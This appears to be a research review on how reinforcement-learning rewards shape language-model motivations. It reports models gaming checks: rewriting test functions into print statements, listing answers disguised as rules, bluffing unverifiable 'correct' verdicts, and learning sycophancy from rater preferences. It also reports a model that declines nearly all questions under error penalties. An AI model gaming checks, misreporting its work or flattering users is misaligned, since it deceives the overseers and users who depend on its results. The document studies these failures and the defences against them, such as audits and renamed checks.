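Between correct responses and accepted errors, whichever is more common gains on the other. The paper doesn't solve the equations for a specific starting point, but doing so shows how a small lead grows. Suppose the policy begins with 30% correct responses, 35% accepted errors and 35% failures.

| Pass rate | Correct responses | Accepted errors | Accepted errors as a share of passes |
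|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (start) | 30% | 35% | 54% |
| 99% | 36% | 63% | 64% |
| 99.9% | 24% | 76% | 76% |

The pass rate rises throughout training, but the share of correct responses rises at first and then falls below its starting level. If training continued forever, the model would produce only the accepted error. If it had started with 35% correct responses and 30% accepted errors, it would instead produce only the correct response, and only because that response was more common at the start.

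Sampling adds a second advantage for common responses. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that if training used every correct response, each would gain probability in proportion to the probability it already had. That alone would preserve their relative odds. But training uses only the responses that the policy samples, and the paper shows that common ones are more likely to be reinforced. A correct response with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups of 16 samples.

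The network's structure can also break a tie between equally successful motivations. In a small experiment by Dymetman, a model writes sequences of three digits from 0 to 2, and a sequence passes if its first and last digits match. Nine of the 27 sequences pass. The model chooses each digit based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first digit when it picks the last. The easiest way for it to pass reliably is to repeat the same digit. When β is 0.1, it writes three zeros 97% of the time and drops six passing sequences that would make up about 49% of the filtered model's output. Networks differ from this toy model, and Dymetman presents the collapse as a prediction about them, not a theorem. If the prediction holds, a motivation that is easy for a network to represent would be favored over an equally successful one that is harder to represent.

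This makes early training important. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a model that gets caught a few times using a particular trick and never tries it again, even though a subtler version would have earned more reward. The order of events would then determine what the model learns, and comparing average rewards would be a poor way to predict its motivations.

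### When accepted errors spread

A real policy uses the same weights for all its responses, so a change that makes one response more likely also affects the others. Moya and colleagues work out when this favors accepted errors. They call the fraction of passing responses that are accepted errors the hacked share, q. If a fraction p of all responses pass, the fraction that are correct is p(1 − q).

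Correctness can rise even as the hacked share of passes grows. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 90% while the hacked share rises from 10% to 30%, correct responses go from 45% to 63% of the total. Correctness falls only when the larger hacked share removes more correct responses than the higher pass rate adds. The checker rewards both kinds of pass equally, so the average reward rises with the pass rate whether correctness rises or falls.

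To find out which way the hacked share moves, the paper compares three directions in the space of the network's weights. Each points towards the change that most increases the log probability of one group of responses: s_G for correct responses, s_H for accepted errors and s_N for responses that fail the check. The logarithm of the odds of an accepted error against a correct response then changes at the rate

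p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

The last term in the brackets is the hack bias, which is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the passes, so training pushes harder towards them the more common they already are.

The other term is the correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the change that favours correct responses over failures also favours accepted errors over correct responses. For example, if most failures are long and rambling, training teaches the model to be brief, and code that stores the expected answers benefits more than correct code if it is even shorter. Negative leakage works against the hack bias. In the example with three responses, leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so accepted errors gain when they make up more than half the passes.

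The researchers tested the formula on artificial tasks where the policy makes one choice per prompt and they could compute every probability exactly. At the start, two-thirds of responses passed. When half of those passing responses were wrong, correctness fell throughout training. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell. When 10% were wrong, correctness rose along with the pass rate.

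In a further experiment, the starting point stayed at 30% and only the features of the responses that failed the check changed. With leakage of +1, correctness rose briefly and then began to fall. With −1, the decline came later, and with −3, there was no decline in the period plotted. So two training runs can begin with the same pass rate and the same hacked share but turn out differently because the checker rejects different wrong answers.

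The formula applies only to the policy at one moment, because training changes all three directions. To test whether the effect still appears in a language model trained in the usual way, the team gave Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, a task with a deliberately weak checker. Each prompt contained six digits and a table of rules for replacing each one with two digits. A correct answer had to get all 12 resulting digits right, but the checker compared only the last two. Every prompt also included a hint that had the last two digits right but at least one mistake before them, so copying the hint produced a wrong answer that the checker accepted.

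The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and failures. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds with 16 responses in each and no KL penalty. The pass rate on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The pass rate rose and correctness fell in all five runs from this starting point. The average results from a second starting mixture showed the same pattern, with correctness falling from 31.2% to 0.5%.

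This is a strong demonstration that GRPO can amplify an error a model already makes. It provides little evidence of how often such errors arise, because the researchers taught the model to copy the hint and made sure copying would work. Accepted errors also outnumbered correct responses before GRPO began.

### What the training record can't reveal

A developer who suspected a problem might look for it in the training record. Moya and colleagues define the record broadly, to include every prompt, response and verdict along with the model's weights, probabilities and gradients. They prove that without further information about what counts as correct, the record can't guarantee that anyone will detect, identify or safely reduce accepted errors.

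Suppose two worlds have the same prompts, checker, starting model and random draws, but every passing response is correct in one world and some are wrong in the other. The model writes the same first response in both worlds and the checker gives it the same verdict, so the algorithm makes the same update. The same holds for every later response, so the two training records are identical. A monitor that relies only on the record must raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither, so it catches errors exactly as often as it raises false alarms.

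Knowing that some passing responses are incorrect doesn't reveal which ones. If the correct and incorrect passes were swapped, the record would be the same. A monitor that labels a given response correctly in one case would mislabel it in the other, so its chance of error is 50% or more in at least one of them.

Because of the same swap, no method that uses only the record can reliably reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct responses. Such a method has to make the same update in both worlds, and an update that reduces only accepted errors in one world reduces only correct responses in the other.

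The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, which bounds how much the probability of accepted errors can change. But for a model that starts with a 70% pass rate, the paper's bound rules nothing out unless β is above 0.15, far higher than in the DeepSeek runs. If the starting model makes many accepted errors, the penalty also preserves them by keeping the policy close to that model.

These results concern guarantees, so a monitor can still succeed on a particular task. The proof allows for every possible division of the passing responses, but someone who knows what a task requires can rule most of them out. For example, a programmer who sees a date-conversion function that contains the test dates and their expected outputs can tell that it's wrong. The programmer needs knowledge from outside the record to interpret the responses in it.

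### What audits add

An audit supplies some of that knowledge by showing whether a passing response is correct. Moya and colleagues use a sample of audited responses to estimate which change to the weights would most increase incorrect responses that pass, then move the weights the opposite way. This correction could also make correct responses less likely, since the two kinds of response often share features. To prevent this, the method first removes any part of the correction that would change the pass rate. If fewer incorrect responses then pass while the pass rate holds steady or rises, correct responses must have increased.

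The language model began from the same checkpoint as before:

| Training | Passed the checker | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with audits of every passing response | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with audits of a random quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Auditing a quarter of the passing responses meant only 72 audits per run on average, which gave at most 72 bits of information about correctness. That was enough to reverse the trend because the model could already do the task, and the audits only had to favour one of two habits over the other.

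The adjustment that protects the pass rate mattered less than the audits. Without it, training against the audited errors still brought correctness to 98.4% with full auditing. The adjustment did make correctness improve faster, though. After five rounds, correctness on a separate set of prompts averaged 85.0% with the adjustment and 65.6% without it.

Random selection gave every passing response a chance of being audited. In experiments with artificial tasks, the team instead fixed the audited responses in advance, and when these covered only a small part of the accepted errors, many errors remained at the end. Developers who audited only one kind of task would run a similar risk. The audits in all these experiments were also always correct. In the digit task, a program could compute the right answer, so developers could have used that program as the checker from the start. Audits would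 be most useful where correctness is hard to establish, but auditors would sometimes be wrong in those cases.

An audit also covers only the response. If a task-seeker and a check-seeker write the same correct function, both pass the audit, so audits can separate their motivations only on tasks where the two models behave differently.

### What the assumptions leave out

The analysis assumes that the checker never rejects a correct response. Real checkers do, for example when a test expects the wrong output or an answer is in an unusual format. Training then makes those correct responses rarer, so correctness can fall even as accepted errors fall. The three limits hold without this assumption, because dropping it only adds to the possible worlds that a monitor has to tell apart. But the assumption matters a good deal for motivations, because wrong rejections give different scores to a task-seeker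 and a check-seeker that would otherwise tie.

Moya and colleagues also hold the checker and the mix of prompts fixed. In practice, developers add tests when they notice a problem. A test that someone writes after reading the model's responses adds new information about correctness, as an audit does, so the limits no longer apply in the same way. The growth formulas also assume exact gradients and tiny steps. The language-model runs used neither and still moved in the predicted direction, but they covered only one small model on one task.

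The theorems cover pass/fail rewards, but the same limits apply to a graded score if its source is equally unable to detect correctness. The argument about two worlds requires only that the feedback be the same in both. Even a score with a thousand possible values produces identical records in both worlds if it depends on the same limited facts about a response as a pass/fail verdict.

A blind graded score would still change what the model learns. Two responses that tie under a pass/fail check might score 0.80 and 0.83, and the best policy would then multiply the odds of the higher-scoring response against the other by exp(0.03/β). This is better than a tie if the correct response scored higher, and worse if the accepted error did, perhaps because a judge likes its confident tone. Developers can't tell which happened from the scores alone. They may have good reason to believe that higher-scoring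 responses are more often correct, but they would need evidence for that from outside the scores.

Suppose the checker in the digit task had awarded half a point for each of the last two digits. This score is graded, but a correct solution and a copied hint would both still earn full marks. A pass/fail check on all 12 digits would separate them, and so would a score for the fraction of all 12 digits that are right, since copied hints would average about 0.58.

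## What pass/fail checks teach a model to exploit

Tone doesn't affect the result when a program grades a response by running tests or comparing the answer with a key. If two responses contain the same working function and one also compliments the user, both pass and get the same advantage, so training creates no incentive to add the compliment or to drop it. A model that already flatters users could therefore keep doing so through thousands of checked episodes.

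A pass/fail check protects against flattery when a program does the grading, not because the result is binary. A user's thumbs-up is also binary, and a compliment may well earn one. But the program doesn't check how the model reached its answer or whether the code works on inputs outside the tests.

### Wrong programs that pass ordinary tests

A model doesn't need a trick to benefit from gaps in the tests. Short programming exercises often come with only a few tests, and some wrong programs pass all of them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public coding benchmarks in which 25% to 28.5% of audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

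A gap in the tests affects training more than random errors in the verdicts would. Another study that Zhang cites found that randomly flipping up to 15% of verdicts did little harm to training. But a gap lets the same wrong program pass every time, so training keeps rewarding that program.

To find out whether models collect this reward, Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 250 short Python exercises, in two versions that differed only in the tests. A response had to pass the original tests in one version (about three per task) and a separate, automatically generated set in the other (about 105 per task). After 400 steps, Zhang scored both versions on new tasks with the larger set. The models trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 percentage points lower, and Zhang's statistical analysis ruled out a gap of more than about 0.75 points.

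The original tests did reward wrong code. Zhang audited all 2,821 responses that earned the reward but failed the larger set of tests, and confirmed a real bug in about 48% of them. But the rate of these accepted errors was flat from the first steps of training, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong outputs. There was no sign that the models had learned to look for gaps in the tests.

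In the digit task of Moya and colleagues, accepted errors crowded out nearly all the correct answers. The likeliest reason for the difference is that one habit, copying the hint, worked on every prompt there. In Zhang's runs, the largest group of accepted errors consisted of 55 wrong programs, all different, which gave the model little to generalise from. Zhang also points to arithmetic experiments in which other researchers planted systematic errors in the checker, and where the damage depended on the pattern of the errors and not on how many there were. So the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts is a poor guide to the danger. It matters more whether a single pattern of behaviour can get through on many tasks. (Zhang's models were small and the runs short, and the paper claims nothing beyond that scale.)

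### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of pattern in a test of inductive reasoning. Each task describes some trains, their cars, and whether each train goes east or west. The model must write a short logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker applies the rule to the listed trains and compares the results with the stated directions.

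A response that only lists the trains that go east also gets every direction right, so it passes without containing a rule. Some responses disguised the list as a rule. For example, GPT-5 wrote in one that a train goes east if it contains any of several named cars.

Helff and colleagues detected these shortcuts by renaming every train and car without changing the colours or other attributes. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, whereas a list of names doesn't. They counted a shortcut whenever a response passed the original check and failed the renamed one. Each model attempted 1,000 tasks, 250 of them hard.

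| Model | Hard tasks solved with a real rule | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

The table supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that shortcuts are specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. The paper bases that conclusion on the models without such training, including GPT-4.5 and the Ministral reasoning models, which took no shortcuts. But GPT-5 nano alone accounts for nearly three-quarters of all the shortcuts. OLMo-3 32B had verifiable-reward training and took none, though OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, took 13. Helff and colleagues also had to presume which training each OpenAI model received.

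Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one against the original check and the other against the renamed one. The first copy scored equally well on both checks for about 250 steps. Then its score on the original check kept rising while its score on the renamed one levelled off, and by the end the two scores were about 3.5 points apart on a scale that goes up to 10. The gap between the second copy's scores stayed near zero.

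This example is also the best defense of automatic checks. The renamed check removed the shortcut, and it is still a program that needs no judge. The researchers could write it because they knew a property that every real rule has and every list lacks. A similar check for "this code does what the user wanted" would be much harder to write, and developers usually think of one only after they have seen the trick.

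### Rewriting the tests

The models took most of their shortcuts on tasks where they rarely found a real rule. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested directly whether earning too little reward honestly pushes a model towards cheating. They trained two small models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems. Passing all the tests earned 3 points, and code that compiled earned half a point. The models also had permission to edit the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested doing so.

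In the first 10 steps or so, many responses rewrote the tests. Most of these attempts failed because the model's own solution couldn't pass the new tests. For the next 15 steps, the models mostly tried to solve the problems and rarely succeeded. Then they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with print statements, which can't fail. This soon dominated training. Both models went through the same stages in all five repetitions.

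When the problems were easier, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them honestly, but the other model, which solved fewer, went back to rewriting. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating. So the same flaw in a checker can be harmless on tasks a model can do but very harmful on tasks it can't. This is a problem for developers, who want to train on hard tasks.

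Wu and Tang concede that a developer can stop this trick more simply by making the tests read-only than by any change to the training. Other ways to reach a scorer may be less obvious. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents in one attack during an evaluation seemed driven mainly by learning how the scorer worked.

### Whether the habit spreads

Such a habit matters much more for a model's motivations if it spreads beyond the task where the model learned it. Zhang cites a 2025 study of reward hacking in production training environments, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, as finding that a model that learns to hack can become broadly misaligned. If so, a flawed test in a coding exercise can affect how the model behaves where there are no tests. The spread can also be partial, as with the Anthropic model that cared about reward hacking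 in code but not in conversation.

Zhang suggests that the spread depends on what the act means to the model. A wrong program written in good faith lacks the "cheating semantics" of a rewritten test, even though both earn the same reward. Zhang's experiment did not test this idea, but Wu and Tang offer some indirect support. They wrote pairs of sentences on everyday subjects that differed only in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut, then used the differences in the model's internal activations to find a direction that represented shortcuts. When they compared attempts that rewrote the tests with attempts that didn't, the cheating attempt scored higher along this direction in 97% of random pairs, compared with 51% to 57% for unrelated directions such as wordiness. A similar direction for deception tracked the cheating less closely.

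These models seem to represent test-rewriting as a kind of shortcut rather than as ordinary problem-solving, so rewarding it could plausibly strengthen a broader tendency than one trick with print statements. That doesn't prove the broader tendency grew stronger, because Wu and Tang measured cheating only on programming problems.

### Penalties for known tricks

Developers can also penalize the model for the tricks they know about. Wu and Tang do this by lowering the reward of attempts that score above their group's average along the shortcut direction. They report that this suppressed cheating more reliably than altering the model's activations while it was writing.

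Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, used simpler penalties on multiple-choice medical questions. Their models were supposed to reason in a marked section and then answer. Some answered without reasoning, and others wrote their reasoning outside the section. Tarek and Beheshti kept the reward for a correct answer but subtracted one penalty if the reasoning resembled stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and another if too much text came before the marked section.

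| Share of responses that gamed the format | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, familiar kind of question | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen, new kind of question | 45% | 20% |
| Llama, familiar kind of question | 11% | 6% |
| Llama, new kind of question | 32% | 36% |

The penalties helped in three of the four cases. The runs were small, with 1,000 training questions and 200 test questions from each source, so Llama's rise and its fall from 11% to 6% may each be due to chance. A bigger weakness is that the researchers detected gaming with the same list of phrases and the same limit on text that the penalties used. A model that had learned to avoid those phrases would appear to have stopped gaming even if it still decided on its answer first. Fifteen human judges preferred the penalised Llama model's responses by more than five to one, but the comparison was with responses from the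 original Llama, which had none of this training.

A composite reward like this fixes what its designers listed. For a format rule that may be all anyone needs.

### Guessing is free

A pass/fail check can teach a model to guess even when the checker has no flaws. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and everything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. A model with probability c of being right earns c points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the model believes about the answer.

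GRPO reinforces guessing when a pass/fail check gives wrong answers and admissions of ignorance the same score. Suppose that in a group of 16 responses, 8 guess and 8 admit ignorance, and one of the guesses is right. The right guess gets an advantage of +3.87, while the seven wrong guesses and the eight admissions each get −0.26. The guesses therefore average +0.26, compared with −0.26 for the admissions.

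Kalai and colleagues propose charging for errors. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a guess earns on average

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. For 75% the formula gives a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip). They want the instructions to state the threshold, so that the model can adjust to it.

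"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, a language model graded responses from 1 to 10, and the rubric suggested that admitting ignorance might score below a fair answer with invented details. Graded scoring doesn't remove the incentive to guess unless someone writes the rubric to do so.

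The same incentive exists in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding only correctness often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy and increases wrong answers in other subjects. The paper's remedy is to add a scoring rule for the model's stated confidence.

A penalty for errors in training can also make a model decline to answer almost everything. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for errors. About 70% of the model's answers were right, so averaged over all the problems, answering scores higher than "I don't know" only if the penalty is below 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. In two runs where the penalty works out at about 9, the model ended up answering at most 3% of new problems.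 In one run with a penalty of about 3, slightly above the break-even point, it kept answering.

Kalai and colleagues' formula gives a penalty of 9 for 90% confidence. A model that could distinguish its confident answers from its uncertain ones would have kept giving the confident ones. This model instead learned a single habit and applied it nearly everywhere. The formula identifies the best behaviour under a penalty, but doesn't guarantee that training will produce it.

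### Claims that no test can confirm

Most of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments concern bluffing. The model must say whether a Python function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm by running the function. Or it can answer "correct", which tests can't confirm, because a function can pass them and still have a bug. In one example, the function should return a term of an arithmetic progression but contains n − 2 where it needs n − 1. Given the input (1, 5, 2), it returns 7 instead of 9.

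The model earns b for answering "correct", and nobody checks that answer. If it answers "buggy", it must also give an input that exposes the bug, and it earns r if the input does so and 0 if it doesn't. Answering "correct" on a buggy program is a bluff that always earns b. In practice, developers would run some tests before rewarding "correct", so the experiment represents the bugs that their tests miss.

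Let p be the chance that the model's attempt to expose a bug succeeds. An attempt then earns pr on average. If k of the n responses in a group bluff and the rest make an attempt, the average advantages are

bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

Whenever a group contains both an attempt and a bluff, training favours the attempt if pr/b is above 1 and the bluff if it is below 1. Before training, a developer can predict which one it will favour by measuring how often the model's attempts succeed.

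Plain pass/fail scoring would give both verdicts the same reward, so r would equal b and the ratio would be p, which can't exceed 1. The honest answer takes work and sometimes fails, so it can't compete with a claim that gets the same reward and never fails. The experiments used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing by it moves the threshold, and for one of the models tested, the threshold would fall to r = b, exactly where a plain pass/fail reward sits.

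The researchers tested the prediction mainly on puzzles in Datalog, a simple logic language, which let them generate as many examples as they wanted and check them exactly. Each puzzle consists of facts, rules and a goal, and the model must decide whether the goal follows from the facts and rules. It can answer "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that follows. A valid proof gets a reward of 1 and a valid list gets a reward of r. To imitate the situation in coding tasks, the researchers deliberately gave a reward of b for "derivable" without a valid proof. Before this, they gave some models extra training that rewarded only valid proofs and lists, which raised p.

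| Task and model | p before training | Highest ratio pr/b at which every run collapsed | Lowest at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.77 | none collapsed | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen 3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
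| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Maths with "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

A run "collapsed" if the model gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of the puzzles or programs where bluffing was possible, and "survived" if it did so on at least 60%. In the maths task, an honest verdict means attempting an answer. No run above 1 collapsed. The ranges for code are wide and many entries come from a single run, so the table is stronger evidence for the rule than for where the threshold lies.

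### Honesty can recover if attempts improve

Attempts survived in some runs slightly below 1. Bluffing earns more reward at the start of these runs, so attempts become rarer. But training also improves the attempts that remain, and if p rises enough before they disappear, attempting comes to earn more reward than bluffing.

To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts with r at random, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training. The average reward was the same at first, but better attempts no longer increased it. On the two-step puzzles at a starting ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker fell to between 6% and 48% honest, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. By the end, p had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to about 1.06. Every lottery run with the same starting ratio collapsed.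 Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, five of the checker runs survived and none of the lottery runs did.

This is a point in favour of automatic checks. The flaw in the reward made bluffing attractive in both sets of runs, and honesty could win only when the attempts were judged accurately. Checking helped even when it came too late. On the three-step puzzles at 0.92, the checked runs ended between 20% and 47% honest, compared with 0.2% or less for the lottery runs.

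Above the threshold, honesty often falls before it rises. "Correct" is a bluff on a buggy program, but it is the right answer on a correct one, and every reward for it there makes the model more likely to use it everywhere. The full condition for a training step to increase honesty is roughly

pr/b > 1 + κ

where κ (kappa) measures the push from the cases in which the unchecked verdict is right. (Strictly, p here gives more weight to the cases on which the model still wavers.) As the model settles on the right verdict in those cases, they stop producing updates and κ shrinks towards zero. On the two-step puzzles at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then climbed back to between 94% and 98%. On code at 1.25 it dropped nearly to zero and was still climbing when training ended. Someone who stopped such a run early would have kept a model that bluffed, under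 a reward that was on its way to producing an honest one.

### Paying too much for finding bugs

If r is too large, the model also starts calling correct programs "buggy". Bottman and Oblomkov estimated from measurements before training that this harm would begin at a ratio of about 2.2 for both code models. After 100 steps at a ratio of 2, the models called correct programs correct 79% and 78% of the time, about as often as before. At a ratio of 3, they did so only 45% and 52% of the time, although they caught more bugs, 93% and 87%. The researchers labelled "buggy" the honest verdict, but a model that calls half of all working code broken is no more honest than one that bluffs.

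Changing the reward during training worked better. On the three-step puzzles, the model first received the extra training that rewarded only valid proofs and lists, then trained on the reward that had made the original model much less honest. In three runs, it stayed at least 67% honest throughout and ended between 78% and 82%. The original model, trained on that second reward from the start, had fallen to between 4% and 15% before partially recovering. The order of two rewards can therefore determine which habit a model ends up with, even if the final reward is the same.

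### What a bluffing model still represents

A model that answers "derivable" to everything might have lost the ability to tell derivable puzzles from underivable ones. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe on the model's internal activations before reinforcement learning. The probe, a simple classifier, learned to separate the two kinds of puzzle. They then applied it, unchanged, to ten models that had collapsed on the two-step puzzles.

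The probe still ranked a derivable puzzle above an underivable one 92% to 99% of the time. But the scores of the underivable puzzles had all moved towards "derivable", so the probe's original cutoff misclassified 55% to 98% of them. The activations still distinguished the two kinds of puzzle, but the threshold at which the model answers "derivable" had shifted. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore call the behaviour bluffing rather than ignorance.

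The evidence covers one 3-billion-parameter model on one artificial task, and being able to read a distinction from the model doesn't show that the model uses it or intends to mislead anyone. The evidence does fit the definition of a motivation as a pattern that favours certain results, because the reward changed the model's answers but left the information behind them largely intact. If so, teaching a collapsed model more logic would do little to help. The ordinary reward wouldn't restore it either, because the checker can't reward honest verdicts that the model never attempts.

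## How graded scores reward pleasing the rater

When two responses contain the same working code and one also compliments the user's plan, tests of the code give both the same result. A rater choosing between them has to rely on something other than the code, and may well give the one with the compliment a higher score.

### From a slight lean to a strong habit

Suppose raters pick the more agreeable of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a made-up figure that is close to measured ones. Each choice becomes a label that records which answer won but not why. A rater who chose an answer because it complimented them and a rater who chose it because its code was easier to read would produce the same label.

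The reward model then learns to predict the labels. Researchers call the usual formula for this, which depends only on the difference between two scores, the Bradley–Terry model. To predict 60%, the network has to score the agreeable answer higher by

ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The network learns which features of a response make it likely to win, rather than memorising a score for every pair. If agreement predicts winning across many pairs, the score will rise with agreement, even on prompts that no rater has seen.

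Training then shifts the model toward the higher-scoring answer. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the relative odds of two responses by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their scores. With a β of 0.1, this raises the odds of the agreeable answer about 58-fold, so a model that began by giving the two answers equally often would end up giving the agreeable one 98% of the time. If a pass/fail check passes both answers, the best policy does not change their relative odds.

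You can also get the same number by raising the raters' odds (1.5 to 1) to the power 1/β, which is 10 here. At a β of 1, the shift would only match the raters' own preference. At the β of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, it would be about 25,000-fold. Even a 51% preference, which would be hard to notice in the labels, produces a 1.5-fold shift at a β of 0.1.

A 60% preference for agreeable answers can also hide a disagreement among raters. Every rater may lean slightly towards agreeable answers, or 60% may always want them while 40% always want blunt ones. The labels and the fitted gap in scores look the same either way. In the second case, the best policy gives agreeable answers 98% of the time, even to the raters who always want blunt ones.

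Raters' taste for agreement competes with everything else they value. Suppose they pick a right answer over a wrong one 75% of the time, so that correctness raises the score by ln 3, or 1.10. If the score gaps for correctness and agreement add up, a blunt right answer outscores an agreeable wrong one by 0.69, and at a β of 0.1 the best policy favours the right answer about 1,000-fold. Now suppose that on a harder question raters like agreement just as much but are worse at recognising the right answer, and pick it only 55% of the time. Correctness then raises the score by just 0.20, and the best policy favours the agreeable wrong answer by nearly 8 to 1.

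### What raters choose

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a bias towards pleasing the rater in human preference data. They define sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of this fault. The researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model fitted to those features correctly predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices on unseen pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

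Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. However, a 56% preference gives a reward gap of 0.24, which at a β of 0.1 still shifts the odds between two responses 11-fold.

Users are sometimes right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates agreement in general from inappropriate agreement, where the response agrees with a claim it should have corrected or qualified. The researchers had a language model grade how agreeable each response was in three sets of human comparisons. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's crowdworker data, the source of Sharma's pairs. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment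 collects choices from annotators in five countries.

| Dataset | Chosen response was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable one chosen, when the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this signal weak and say it undermines the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter by preferring flattery. The last column, calculated from the others, is less reassuring. When the two responses differed in agreeableness, raters in two of the datasets chose the more agreeable one almost as often as in the made-up example. Unlike the example, though, these comparisons don't hold quality equal, so some of this preference is just raters choosing better answers that happen to agree.

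Some raters reward agreement with users who are wrong, but others don't. In HH-RLHF, when the user made a valid factual claim, raters chose the more agreeable response 14.5 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. For invalid claims about morals or other people, that margin was only 3.4 points. For the same kind of invalid claim, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. The difference seems to depend on who is asked and how.

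A reward model can learn to favor agreement even from good labels. If most users in a dataset are right, responses that agree with them will mostly deserve to win, and the reward model may learn to score agreement itself highly, even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they audited the labels without training a model on them.

### When training makes a model agree more

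Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out exactly when optimising a score increases agreement with false beliefs. They divide the possible responses to a mistaken user into those that agree and those that correct. Let p be the starting model's probability of agreeing. Let M_agree be the average of exp(score/β) over its agreeing responses, and M_correct the same average over its corrections. Under the best policy, the probability of agreeing becomes

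p × M_agree / (p × M_agree + (1 − p) × M_correct)

This is higher than p exactly when M_agree is greater than M_correct. The main theorem extends the result to any measurable behaviour, which increases if it is positively correlated with exp(score/β) among the starting model's responses. Training therefore makes a behaviour more common if it is overrepresented among the highest-scoring responses.

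According to the paper, a model that almost never agrees with the mistake has little agreement to amplify. Strong pressure can still make such a model agree often. A 58-fold shift in the odds would raise its agreement rate from 1% to 37%.

When β is large, and the pressure therefore weak, the condition reduces to a comparison of average scores. As β shrinks, rare high scores count for more and can reverse the result. Suppose every correction scores 1, and agreeing responses score 0 except for one in 20 that is persuasive enough to score 3. Training reduces agreement when β is 1 but increases it when β is 0.5, because the few persuasive responses then outweigh the many poor ones. A reward model that scores truthful responses higher on average can therefore still train a model to agree, if the model can occasionally write a very convincing wrong answer.

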